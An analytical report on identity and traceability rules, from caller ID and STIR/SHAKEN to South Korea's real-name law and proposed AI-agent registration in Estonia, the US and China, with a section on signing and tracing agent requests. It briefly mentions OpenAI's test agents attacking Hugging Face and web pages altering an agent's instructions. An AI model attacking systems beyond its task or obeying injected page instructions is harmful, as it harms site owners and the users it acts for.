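Before caller ID, someone who kept getting obscene calls could ask the phone company for a "trap", a device that recorded the number of every incoming call. Traps were expensive and rarely led to a conviction, although a warning from the police often stopped the caller. In October 1967, customers reported to the Bell System 52,334 abusive calls, and only 78 resulted in convictions.

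New Jersey Bell began offering two easier methods of identifying callers in late 1987. Caller-ID showed the caller's number on a display that cost about $70, plus $6.50 a month. Call Trace cost $1 each time and needed no equipment. The customer dialled a code after a call, and the company recorded the caller's number for the authorities without telling the customer.

Clarke (1990), in *Deterring Obscene Phone Callers*, compared 57 telephone exchange areas that had both services in the summer of 1989 with 155 that had neither. In the areas with the services, the company's Annoyance Call Bureau handled about 25 percent fewer cases from June to September 1989 than in the same months of 1988. In the other areas, it handled about 4 percent fewer. Six of the 57 areas already had the services in 1988, so the real difference may be slightly larger.

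The comparison group makes this better evidence than the before-and-after figures for SIM registration, but a fall in cases isn't necessarily a fall in calls. The bureau was replacing traps with cases based on Call Trace, and the police usually opened a Call Trace case only after three to five successful traces, so a woman who would have been given a trap in 1988 might not have been counted in 1989. Customers used Call Trace 23,728 times in October 1989, while the bureau had been opening only about 300 such cases a month. Other customers may have bought a display and dealt with the caller themselves. Clarke thought only a survey of customers in both kinds of area could show whether fewer people were getting abusive calls.

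Clarke found no sign that callers had switched to victims in areas without the services, since cases fell slightly there too. In an earlier trial in Hudson County, requests for traps fell by a third in the county and rose by more than 50 percent in the rest of the state, which Clarke thought might be displacement. But the county had only about 200,000 of New Jersey Bell's roughly 3.2 million customers, so if requests were spread evenly among customers, the fall there came to about 2 percent of the state's total, far too little to explain the rise elsewhere.

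Fewer than 1 percent of Hudson County's customers had subscribed to Caller-ID when traps fell by a third. If the service caused the fall, it mostly protected people who didn't have it, presumably because callers couldn't tell who did. Clarke worried that the deterrent would wear off once callers realised how small the risk was, as happened with drunk drivers after Britain introduced the breathalyser. The 1989 results suggest the effect lasted at least a year or so.

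A visible number may deter a caller because the victim can respond immediately. She might recognise the number, since about a quarter of British victims in one poll thought they knew who had called them. Even if she doesn't, she can tell the caller that she will report him. With a SIM register, she first has to persuade the police to look up the number. However, every area with Caller-ID also had Call Trace, so Clarke couldn't separate their effects. Call Trace let victims have the number recorded without anybody's permission, which may have mattered more than being able to see it.

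Showing the number also exposes innocent callers, such as women phoning from a refuge or people passing on information anonymously. Britain let callers hide their number from the recipient by dialling 141, but BT could still trace them for the police. According to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, the police prosecuted or cautioned some 2,500 malicious callers between July 1992 and 1995.

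### How American phone companies sign calls

Caller ID became much less useful once internet calling made it easy to display a false number, a practice called spoofing. A scammer in another country can make a call appear to come from the victim's bank. Congress responded in 2019 with a law requiring phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system for signing calls, on their internet-based networks by June 30, 2021.

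The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digitally signed message containing the caller's number, the company's own name and a grade called an attestation. The message travels with the call. The recipient's phone company uses a public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message. It can then use the grade in deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam. The attestation records how much the signing company claims to know:

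| Attestation | Does the company know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No, or not well enough (typical of calls from abroad) | No |

A call can correctly receive an A attestation and still be fraudulent. If a fraudster rents 1,000 numbers from a phone company that has checked his identity, he is entitled to use them and his calls qualify for an A. The system can stop him from displaying the number of his victim's bank, but it can't detect what he plans to say.

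### Robocalls since 2021

The call-protection company YouMail estimates that Americans received about 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025, and that the annual total has stayed between roughly 50 billion and 55 billion for five years (Telecompetitor, *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*). Volume may have fallen somewhat since. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports 48.7 billion robocalls for the 12 months to July 2026, about 7 percent below the 2025 figure. But July was the busiest month in a year, and volume had risen more than 15 percent since October.

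These totals are a rough guide to abuse. Only 49 percent of July's robocalls were telemarketing or suspected scams, and some telemarketing is legal. There is also no similar country without STIR/SHAKEN for comparison, so we can't rule out that robocalls would have increased considerably without it. Some scammers may have switched to texts, which the system doesn't sign. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes for Stronger Rules to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) puts scam robocalls and texts together at 29.6 billion in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many scammers switched.

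The signatures are a more direct test, and many unwanted calls carry the highest rating, an A. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter signing rules, cites an estimate that 48 percent of illegal calls have an A. Among the companies that sign the most robocalls, 93.4 percent of robocalls had one. Both figures come from Numeracle, which sells identity verification for business callers and argues that phone companies shouldn't vouch for their own customers. The figures don't show how many of the attestations were false, because some of the callers may have had the right to use their numbers.

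Calls from invalid numbers are better evidence of false attestations, because no customer can have the right to use one. According to data that the call-analysis company TNS submitted to the FCC, certain large carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of these calls in the first half of 2025, and smaller carriers gave an A to 57 percent. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half carried an A or a B. That result is harder to interpret, because a carrier can correctly give a B without checking the number.

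In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls with an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. The numbers were spoofed, but Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of the calls an A-level attestation, relying only on its customer's certification that it could use the numbers. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle the case. The signature still carried Lingo's name, which could help investigators find the company that had let the calls onto the network.

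Phone companies have a financial reason to be careless because they earn money from the calls they carry. Many calls are also unsigned. TNS found that 85 percent of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5 percent between smaller ones. The FCC has proposed that companies refuse unsigned calls on internet-based networks. Until it adopts such a rule, fraudsters can still use companies that don't sign calls, as well as those that sign every call.

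### The register of phone companies

The FCC also keeps a register of phone companies, the Robocall Mitigation Database. Each company must file its business details and a plan for preventing illegal calls, and other companies may accept calls directly from it only while it is listed. Removing a company therefore cuts it off from American networks, much as disconnecting a SIM card cuts off a subscriber. The register has over 11,000 filings, and the country has about 471 million phone connections, so the FCC has far fewer registrants to check than it would with a SIM register.

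The FCC has used this power often, removing more than 1,400 companies since January 2025 (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). The eight companies it removed on November 13 had failed to answer repeated questions about where suspected illegal calls came from. Companies are supposed to answer such requests within 24 hours. The FCC had removed another 14 companies in September (FCC, 2026). Once it removes a company, the others have two days to block that company's calls.

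Most of the 1,400 removals came from a sweep for faulty paperwork, so enforcement was less selective than the total suggests. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct deficient filings or explain why they should not be removed, and in August 2025 it removed over 1,200 of them. Some of those companies may have carried illegal calls, but others may have been tiny or defunct.

Removing the companies that carry the most illegal calls could matter much more. The conferencing company ZipDX analysed a set of calls and found that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal ones and 45 for 90 percent. If that is typical, the FCC could disrupt most illegal calls by removing fewer than 1 percent of the companies on its register. The effect would last only if the people behind those companies couldn't quickly start new ones.

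Robocallers can often keep operating under a new company name, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). One Owl Telecom had the same staff, internet addresses and customers as two companies the FCC had already warned. The agency also suspects that some people file entries for companies that don't exist yet, so that they have another listed name ready when they lose the current one.

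The FCC has asked whether companies should have to obtain a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the company doesn't. A bank would have to examine every new company, and the FCC could collect unpaid fines from the bank. This might work better than asking for more documents, because persuading a bank to guarantee a company costs more than inventing another company name, which is almost free. But it would also burden small, honest companies, and the FCC hasn't adopted it. In November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American numbers, according to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026).

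### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea's real-name rule for website comments began in June 2007 with 37 major sites, according to APC, a network of digital rights groups with a Korean member that fought the rule. It eventually covered sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Supporters wanted to reduce libel, false rumours and abuse after several celebrities had killed themselves, allegedly because of malicious comments, according to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012).

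A site had to verify each person's identity before letting them post, typically by matching their name to their resident registration number, a national identity number. Other readers could still see only a nickname, so the target of an abusive comment knew no more about who wrote it than before. The police, however, could identify the writer more easily.

South Korea's real-name rule had a small measured effect. Figures attributed to the Korean communications regulator put malicious comments at 13.9 percent of posts in 2007 and about 13 percent in 2008, a relative fall of 6 to 7 percent. The rule was already in force for half of 2007, which may hide part of its effect. But the figures have no comparison group, and they would also show a fall if abusive users moved to foreign sites.

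South Korea's Constitutional Court noted that people had moved to overseas sites where they could stay anonymous, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage (BBC News, *South Korea's real-name net law is rejected by court*, 2012). In 2009 Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than verify names, but users could get around this by choosing another country in their settings.

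The rule also gave websites more reason to hold identity data. In July 2011, when South Korea had about 49 million people, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. Many Korean sites had collected resident registration numbers before 2007, so the rule was not solely to blame, but it made it harder for sites to stop collecting them. Anyone with a stolen name and number could also pass the identity check as that person.

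On August 23, 2012, the court's eight judges unanimously struck the rule down. According to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), they held that a restriction on free expression needs a clear public benefit, and they had not seen a sharp decline in illegal posts. They also thought fear of punishment discouraged people from criticising those in power. This effect is even harder to measure than abuse, because nobody can count the comments people decided not to write.

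Identity checks continued after the ruling. Most websites could no longer collect identity numbers, but mobile operators still could, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013* (2013). In 2022 the court voted five to four to uphold identity checks for message boards run by public institutions, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

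### How often crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have mostly studied whether physical measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras displace crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects meant to make particular crimes harder or riskier. Many evaluations looked for more than one kind of displacement, such as a move to nearby streets or to a different type of crime, so the review covered 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of them. In 27 percent, crime also fell in places or at times that the project didn't cover. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits, and the fall in Hudson County among people without a Caller-ID display may be an example.

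The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concludes that displacement of crime is the exception and, when it occurs, is usually smaller than the gains. A later review, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), found no significant overall change in crime nearby, with a tendency towards benefit. The evaluation organisation 3ie has rated its confidence in that review as low. Another review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, found 43 studies of displacement in areas larger than crime hot spots.

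This is good evidence against assuming that all crime moves. But the 26 percent is the share of observations with signs of displacement, and an observation counts once whether 5 percent of the crime moved or 90 percent. It therefore can't be used in the net reduction formula as s, the share of departing misuse that reappears elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. About half of the more than 200 available evaluations never examined displacement or diffusion.

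Identity rules for calls and websites probably cause more displacement than better locks do, because switching websites or phone companies is easier than moving to a new area. A burglar who moves to another neighbourhood has to learn its streets and find somewhere to sell what he steals. A Korean commenter could open a foreign website in seconds, and a robocall business can send its calls through another phone company without relocating. Displacement also depends on the type of offender. A man who makes obscene calls on impulse may just stop when it becomes risky, while a company that earns its living from illegal calls has a strong incentive to look for another route.

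### Conditions for an effective identity rule

The New Jersey services differed from the less successful rules in who could use the identity, what the system checked during each call or post, and how soon someone could respond.

| Rule | Who could use the identity | What the system checked at the time of use | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller ID and Call Trace | The recipient of the call | The number of the phone line | The recipient at once, the police later |
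| STIR/SHAKEN | Mainly phone companies | The signature, but not whether the attestation was true | The recipient's phone company at once, the FCC later |
| Korean real-name rule | The website and investigators | The account, whose owner might have borrowed an identity | Investigators, usually after a complaint |
| SIM registration | The operator and the state | Only that the SIM card was active | The police, usually after a complaint |

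An identity seems to deter abuse best when the potential victim can see it or act on it. Only the New Jersey study supports this directly, and most of the calls in it came from amateurs. Seeing the number would do little for someone called from a stranger's SIM card, and might even make things worse, because people tend to trust local numbers.

The check also has to happen at the time of the abuse, and whoever performs it needs a reason to be truthful. New Jersey Bell's equipment identified the line during the call, and the caller had no control over the result. A modern call is also signed when it is made, but the signature relies on a claim by a company the caller is paying. Signatures on AI agents' requests would have the same weakness if the signer profited from careless vouching.

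Finally, someone has to act on the identity. A police officer's phone call to an obscene caller can be enough, even without a conviction. But the action has to burden the offender more than starting again would, so the FCC's removals will achieve little against people who can file under another name the following week.

The FCC has proposed that when a phone shows that a call has an A-level attestation, it must also show the caller's verified identity. This would again give recipients useful information before they answer, if phone companies check their customers honestly. Otherwise, a fraudster's call would arrive with a verified name on the screen, and more people may believe him.

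## Which rules for registering AI agents have been proposed?

None of the main proposals would require every AI agent to carry a registered identity. Estonia's cabinet has approved a bill that would let each person register a code for one agent. The code is meant mainly to show when an agent is acting for a person, and for whom. A bill in the US Senate would make companies register before their agents could use a special interface on the largest online platforms. It is mainly about competition and protecting the people who use agents. China has published a technical standard that includes identity codes for agents. The standard is meant mainly to help agents connect with one another securely and cheaply. Preventing crime is at most a secondary aim of these proposals, so we shouldn't expect any of them to work like SIM registration.

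### Estonia's agent code

On June 17, 2026, Estonian Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes" for agents, according to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The codes would let Estonians use agents without sharing the electronic identity they use to prove who they are online and sign documents. Sharing it is risky because software that logs in as a person can do whatever that person can do. Under the plan, a person or company could, for example, let an agent view data but not change it, or make payments only up to a set amount. Michal also wanted it to be clear who was acting for whom and "who is ultimately responsible".

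The June plan was meant to provide both authorisation and traceability, but the draft law that followed is much narrower. The government first intended to let both individuals and companies register agents, and to allow several agents per person, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). It then cut this to one agent per individual and none for companies, and will see how the system works before going further. A shared register would link the code to a person, so authorities could check on whose behalf an agent is acting.

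The cabinet approved the bill on November 12, but it will become law only if parliament passes it. The bill would amend the Public Information Act, which governs state databases, among other things. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) says it would "let people register" an agent code. That wording suggests registration would be voluntary, and Daily Baltic mentions no penalty for using an agent without a code.

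Leaving out companies makes the register much less useful for tracing faults, because the code identifies the principal but not the deployer. Suppose a travel company's booking agent malfunctions and reserves forty seats for each of a hundred customers. The authorities could use the register to find the customers, but to identify the company they would have to ask the customers which service they had used.

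The limit of one agent each is also awkward for honest users. Someone who uses one company's agent to sort her email and another's to book flights would have to choose which of them gets the code. An unintended advantage is that the limit would restrict how many codes each recruit could supply to a criminal syndicate. Singapore's cap on SIM cards seems to have had this effect, and a cap of one would be stricter. But criminals would have no reason to buy codes from recruits if agents without codes could still work.

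### Objections to the Estonian draft

Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism of the draft bill. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and recommended that ministries not approve it as written. No ministry approved it by the deadline, Daily Baltic reported on October 26. The State Chancellery was the only government body that approved it. The cabinet backed the bill less than three weeks later.

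The company's main technical objection was that registration alone doesn't make an agent secure. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said an agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, about as secure as an Estonian ID card. Suppose a bank normally asks for an ID card and a PIN before it makes a transfer, but accepts instructions from any agent whose code is in the register. A thief who copies the code or takes over the agent no longer needs the card, and can take more if the owner has given the agent more authority.

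Cybernetica may have a commercial interest in stricter requirements, since it developed the cryptography behind Smart-ID, one of Estonia's login systems, but its argument is still good. Websites made a similar mistake when they treated a working phone number as evidence of a separate person, which let vendors build businesses selling verification codes.

Liina Vahtras, the economy and industry minister, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, but would not give agents identities of their own. This answers part of Ansper's objection, because a label doesn't need to be as secure as an ID card if nobody relies on it to approve a payment. But a label also can't stop an agent from spending too much, so this gives up much of what Michal had promised in June, when the government's announcement referred to "digital identities".

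The label also works only if the agent uses it. An agent that logs in with its owner's password will usually look like the owner. The code could still help an honest owner. If her agent bought the wrong ticket, a record that the agent made the purchase might help her in a dispute with the seller. Vahtras has cited agents that shop with their owners' credit card details as an example of why the state should regulate agents, and a voluntary code makes some sense for that sort of problem.

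It isn't entirely clear which of these purposes the government now has in mind. In November, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), in the business newspaper Деловые ведомости, gave the purpose as distinguishing a person's actions from an agent's and ensuring that agents' actions are safe, controllable and linked to a specific person. The second aim goes well beyond labelling. It also reported that supporters called the plan a bold step while critics called it a PR stunt. In September, *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026) had presented registration as a way to close an "accountability gap". By late October, the draft no longer let businesses register.

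### How Estonian public services would check an agent's authority

The identity code concerns how a person gives an agent authority, but it leaves open how a public service can verify what the agent is authorized to do. A separate state project, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, addresses this problem and also covers how the service keeps evidence of what happened. The project runs from May 2026 to April 2028 with a budget of €1 million.

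The project separates three kinds of permission. An agent may retrieve information, take an action such as submitting an application, or need a person to approve or sign something. An agent with one permission shouldn't automatically get another. For example, an agent helping a homeowner with a building permit might be allowed to collect her property records but not to submit the application, which might still need her signature. She should also be able to withdraw a permission and have the service refuse any further action under it.

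These distinctions are sensible and come closer to meeting Ansper's objection than the code does. But the authority hasn't settled on a detailed design. It plans to examine existing standards and then test one complete service process, including where a person must step in. Estonians could therefore have agent codes well before most public services are ready to handle them.

Aruait could eventually make registration compulsory in practice. If the tax office and the land register refused agents that couldn't prove their authority, anyone who wanted to use an agent there would need a credential those offices accepted. That would protect public services from impostors, but it wouldn't stop an agent that sends fraudulent messages to pensioners, because such an agent never needs to contact a public service. The project's stated benefits are less paperwork, better services for a country with a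 shrinking workforce, and less dependence on foreign technology.

### The AI AGENT Act in the United States

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026. He introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Warner is the only sponsor listed there. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill as pending in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

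Warner's bill aims to do what its official title says, "To promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs". Warner worries that the largest platforms will favour their own agents and shut out others. The bill would give people a right to choose an outside agent to shop, post and manage their accounts for them. Platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to provide an interface that these agents can use on the same terms as a person. Agents would have to be registered to use that interface.

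The June draft of the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a competition bill, would require the "custodial user agent provider" to register. This is mostly the deployer. If a traveller used a travel company's agent, the company would have to register, but the traveller wouldn't. The definition also includes anyone who runs an agent for their own use. Someone who uses an open-weight model on their own computer to buy concert tickets would therefore have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before their agent could use a large ticket seller's interface.

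Each provider would register once for all its agents, so the register would contain far fewer names than a SIM register unless many people start running their own agents. DLA Piper, another law firm, expects the register also to track which agents users have chosen (DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026)), although the draft's registration clause covers only providers. Tracking users' choices would reveal much more about individuals than a list of companies does, because it would show which company's software has access to each person's accounts.

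### How much FTC registration would check

The draft doesn't specify what a provider must tell the FTC. It lets the agency accept self-attestation, which is a provider's own declaration that it meets the terms. The FTC or an approved certification body would have 180 days to evaluate each registration. A provider has to register before its agents use the interface, but the draft doesn't clearly require it to wait for the evaluation. If it doesn't have to wait, a dishonest company could operate for up to six months before anyone checked its declaration.

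Some robocallers have stayed on the FCC's register of phone companies by filing again under another name, and AI agent providers could do the same under the draft. A certification body might catch them, since these bodies are expected to publish standards and assess providers periodically. A certified provider would be presumed to comply with the law, though the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence.

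To keep certifiers independent, the draft prohibits them from getting most of their revenue from a single agent provider or large platform. But a certifier could still get all its revenue from agent providers as a group, and one known for failing applicants might lose customers to a more lenient competitor. Phone companies that sign calls for paying customers have a similar conflict of interest.

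The duties in the draft mostly protect the agent's user. An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or use the user's data for advertising. Users can't waive these protections. The agent must also keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. Warner wants agents to be "accountable to the people they serve", according to a June statement by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

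This works well when the user is honest, but the agent is supposed to serve a fraudster just as faithfully. The draft exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete, so a careful criminal could give that instruction before starting. Police might still get evidence from the platform, but the agent's own records would be little help.

The FTC could deregister a provider if the provider or its agents violated the draft's duties, but an agent that helps its user cheat strangers may not have violated any of them. The duty to act with ordinary care might cover this case, but the draft doesn't state this explicitly. Platforms have a clearer power to refuse an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". They may also refuse one whose provider hasn't registered or whose user has withdrawn consent.

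A platform that turned away an agent on security grounds would have to give the provider its reasons, report to the FTC and allow time, provisionally 14 days in the draft, to fix the problem. The platform could keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider could then appeal to the FTC. Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* points to the danger that large technology companies will use security as a pretext for excluding rivals. These procedures should make that harder, but they would also make it slower and more expensive to exclude a dishonest provider permanently.

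The FTC would count every affected user as a separate violation when it set a fine, so penalties could be severe. This would give a company with a million customers a strong reason to obey, but not a shell company with no assets, which is more likely to be running a fraud.

### Agents the American bill leaves out

The biggest gap is that an agent can use a platform without going through the special interface. It can control its user's browser, log in with the user's password and click buttons as a person would. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that work this way and instead creates a separate "door" for registered ones. A platform may forbid such agents in its terms and try to detect them. But registration is required only for using the interface, so someone who wants to avoid it can use the ordinary login page.

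The bill would not cover most websites, because few have 50 million American customers. An agent that sends email, makes phone calls or probes a small company's network for weaknesses may never use a covered platform. When Warner introduced the bill, he cited an attack by OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Those agents weren't acting for consumers, so registering consumer agents might not have covered them.

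According to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, the bill's technical prerequisites were also not in place, which was probably why Warner had started with a discussion draft. The bill's deadlines look ambitious. It gives NIST, the government's standards agency, 180 days to find or write standards for limited and revocable permissions, for checking whether an agent has a registered provider, and for auditable records. The FTC would get a year to write the main regulations.

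The bill also does not specify who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than she expected. The register would show which company ran the agent, but that is of limited use to her until the law establishes whether she, the hotel, the platform or that company bears the loss. Warner has asked the Treasury what protection bank customers would have if fraudsters manipulated their agents.

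### China's agent identity standard

China's plan has the widest stated scope. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the country's market regulator released a national standard for connecting AI agents with one another on June 26, 2026, including a unified system for managing the identities of all agents. The standard's seven parts include the overall architecture, the creation of identity codes and agents' use of tools. Companies that follow the standard could connect their agents to standardised components, which should reduce costs and bring products to market sooner.

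The standard is probably voluntary. Under Chinese law, mandatory national standards mainly cover matters such as health, safety and national security, while companies can choose whether to follow recommended ones. This standard was promoted as a way to cut development costs, which suggests it is recommended, and Cao mentions no penalty for ignoring it. But security was also among its stated aims, and a recommended standard can become compulsory if a later regulation refers to it. Companies may also have little choice if state customers or large platforms insist on it.

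China already requires phone companies and many online services to verify their users' identities, but how the agent codes relate to these real-name rules is less certain. Cao doesn't connect the two systems, which may be formally separate but could still work together. If a code led investigators to the company running an agent, that company would often have its customer's phone number, and the number should lead to a name. China could then trace many agents to a person without creating a new register of people. This wouldn't work for someone who ran an open-weight model at home and gave it no code.

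A government that already has real-name records could also use agent codes to track what people do through their agents, such as what they read or buy. There is no evidence that the standard is meant for this. But SIM registers have been used for new purposes since they were created, and agent records could reveal much more than a phone number does.

### How far the proposals are from a universal duty

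A universal duty would require every agent to have an identifier that leads to a responsible person or company, and somebody to refuse agents without one. SIM registration comes fairly close to this for phones, because an unregistered card doesn't connect. Estonia's bill covers one agent per person and apparently obliges nobody to register. The American bill obliges providers to register, but only for one way of using a small number of very large platforms. China's standard is meant for all agents, but companies can probably ignore it.

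A fraudster could run an agent on his own computer and have it email pensioners while posing as their grandchildren. He wouldn't need an Estonian code to do this. The American bill wouldn't apply unless his agent used a covered platform's interface, and the Chinese standard appears to carry no penalty that would deter him. The proposals would have more influence on companies that want customers, banks and public offices to trust their agents than on criminals like those who buy SIM cards in other people's names. Those companies are easier to regulate, and their mistakes may turn out to be a larger problem than deliberate crime.

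| | Estonia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Individuals, one agent each | Companies that run agents for users, and people who run their own | Apparently companies that build or run agents |
| Compulsory? | Apparently not | Only to use the interface of a platform with over 50 million US customers | Probably not |
| What is recorded | A code linked to a person | Provider's registration, on terms the FTC would set; the agent keeps a log of its actions | An identity code for each agent |
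| Who can look it up | Authorities | FTC, and platforms checking registration status; users can see their own agent's log | Unclear |
| Consequence of not complying | No known penalty | Loss of access, deregistration or fines | No known penalty |
| Main purpose | Telling people from their agents, and accountability | Competition and protection of users | Connecting agents securely and cheaply |
| Status | Approved by cabinet on November 12, 2026 | In Senate committee since July 21, 2026 | Published on June 26, 2026 |

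## How could an agent's action be traced to a responsible person?

An investigator would start with the records of whoever dealt with the agent, use them to find the company that ran it, and ask that company which customer the agent was working for. The cryptography for this already exists. Checking the customer's identity properly at the start is harder, and so is keeping the trail intact when one agent hands work to another. No finished standard covers the whole trail, and only one of 30 major agents surveyed at the end of 2025 signed its requests to websites.

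### One purchase from start to finish

A traveller who wants a flight to Lisbon for under $400 opens an account with the travel company that runs the agent, and the company checks who she is. It might examine her passport or only send a code to her email address.

She then gives the agent a limited permission, a small digital document that records which agent may act, for whom, what it may do and until when. Hers allows one flight to Lisbon, for less than $400, before midnight. She could instead type her card number into the chat and tell the agent to stay within budget, but South, Marro and colleagues (2025) warn in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that this depends on the agent being reliable and resisting attacks. They would rather have the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit.

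When the agent finds a seat for $380, it signs its request to the airline. The travel company has already created two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it publishes. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for this request, and the airline uses the public key to check it. The check fails if anyone has changed the request since it was signed. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

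The airline checks that the permission covers this flight at this price and that the traveller hasn't revoked it, then sells the ticket. Both companies keep a log of the request, the signature and the permission.

Suppose the card turns out to be stolen. The police get the agent's identifier from the airline's log and trace it to the travel company. The company's own log links the identifier to an account, and the account to whatever identity the company checked at the start.

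| Link | What a successful check shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Someone showed an accepted document or controlled an email address | The document or address may be another person's |
| Permission | Someone using the account allowed this purchase | A thief may have been using the account |
| Signature | Someone with the private key signed this request | The key may be stolen, or a web page may have altered the agent's instructions |
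| Revocation status | The permission was valid when the airline last checked | The customer may have withdrawn it since |
| Logs | What each company recorded | A company may have recorded it wrongly or deleted it |

The customer's identity is probably the weakest link for catching criminals. In South and colleagues' design, the permission must be cryptographically tied to the person who gave it, but an email account can serve as that person's identity. Criminals can open accounts with cheap rented phone numbers, so a valid chain of signatures could lead police to somebody who doesn't exist. A stricter check at the start would help, but it would bring back straw registration, as stricter checks did with SIM cards.

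### What a valid signature leaves open

The most advanced signing standard for agents comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent's signed request would carry the web address where its operator publishes its public keys. A website fetches the key from that address and checks the signature. It can then recognise the same operator in later requests, and block or limit its agents if they misbehave.

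Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, caution that a valid signature shows only that somebody with a key published at a particular address signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to send it again before the signature expires. Operators can also abandon one address and set up another, much as robocallers have filed under new company names. The protocol is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised" and does not cover identifying human users.

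A signature doesn't prove that an AI agent made the request. An ordinary script can use an agent's credentials just as it can use a person's password, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). This matters little to an investigator, who wants to find the responsible person whatever software they used, but it matters more to a website that offers agents special access.

Revoking a permission may not stop an agent immediately. If the airline downloads a list of cancelled permissions every hour, a permission that the traveller cancels at 3:05 may still work at 3:55. Checking at every purchase removes this delay, but then the airline can't sell tickets to agents while the revocation service is down. Permissions that expire after a few minutes are a reasonable compromise for a single purchase, but they work less well for an agent that monitors fares for a month.

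How many agents a revocation stops also depends on what is revoked. Cancelling the traveller's permission stops one agent from buying one ticket, while withdrawing the travel company's key stops the agents of all its customers. A website that can see only the company's key must either tolerate one bad customer or shut out thousands of honest ones.

### Identifiers for individual agents

An identifier for each running agent would avoid that choice. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving one to every instance, which is roughly one user's chat session. The identifier would combine a code shared by all instances of the system with a code unique to that instance. It could come with other information, such as past incidents and links to any agents that the instance created or that created it.

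An attacker could defeat such an identifier by altering it on its way to the website, forging one in another company's name, or attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing technology could address all three attacks. Encrypted connections protect the identifier in transit, signatures show who issued it, and other methods can tie it to a particular agent's output.

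Chan and colleagues describe an investigation in which a user's agent creates several sub-agents to make scam phone calls, some of them through other AI companies. The phone company records each sub-agent's identifier with its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links between identifiers back to the original agent, then use its deployer's records to find the user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might have found the user anyway from internet addresses, so the identifiers may only save time.

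The bigger problem with the example is that a scammer could use a company that issues no identifiers, or run the agents himself. The phone company could then refuse service to agents without identifiers, but Chan and colleagues don't recommend this as a general rule. They favour limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and think services should still admit agents without identifiers. They would attach a user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as access to critical infrastructure. They also warn that an attacker's agent could pose as somebody else's, so investigators shouldn't treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

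South and colleagues extend this proposal to include the person's permission. Their design builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another or give an app access to their calendar. A website should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person allowed the action. This is probably easier to adopt than a new identity system because many websites already use these standards. The permission can also record what an agent is unable to do, which would help with honest mistakes. In one of their examples, a doctor's agent that can't process video gives a diagnosis without seeing a recorded assessment. The medical portal could have requested a human review if the permission had recorded this limitation.

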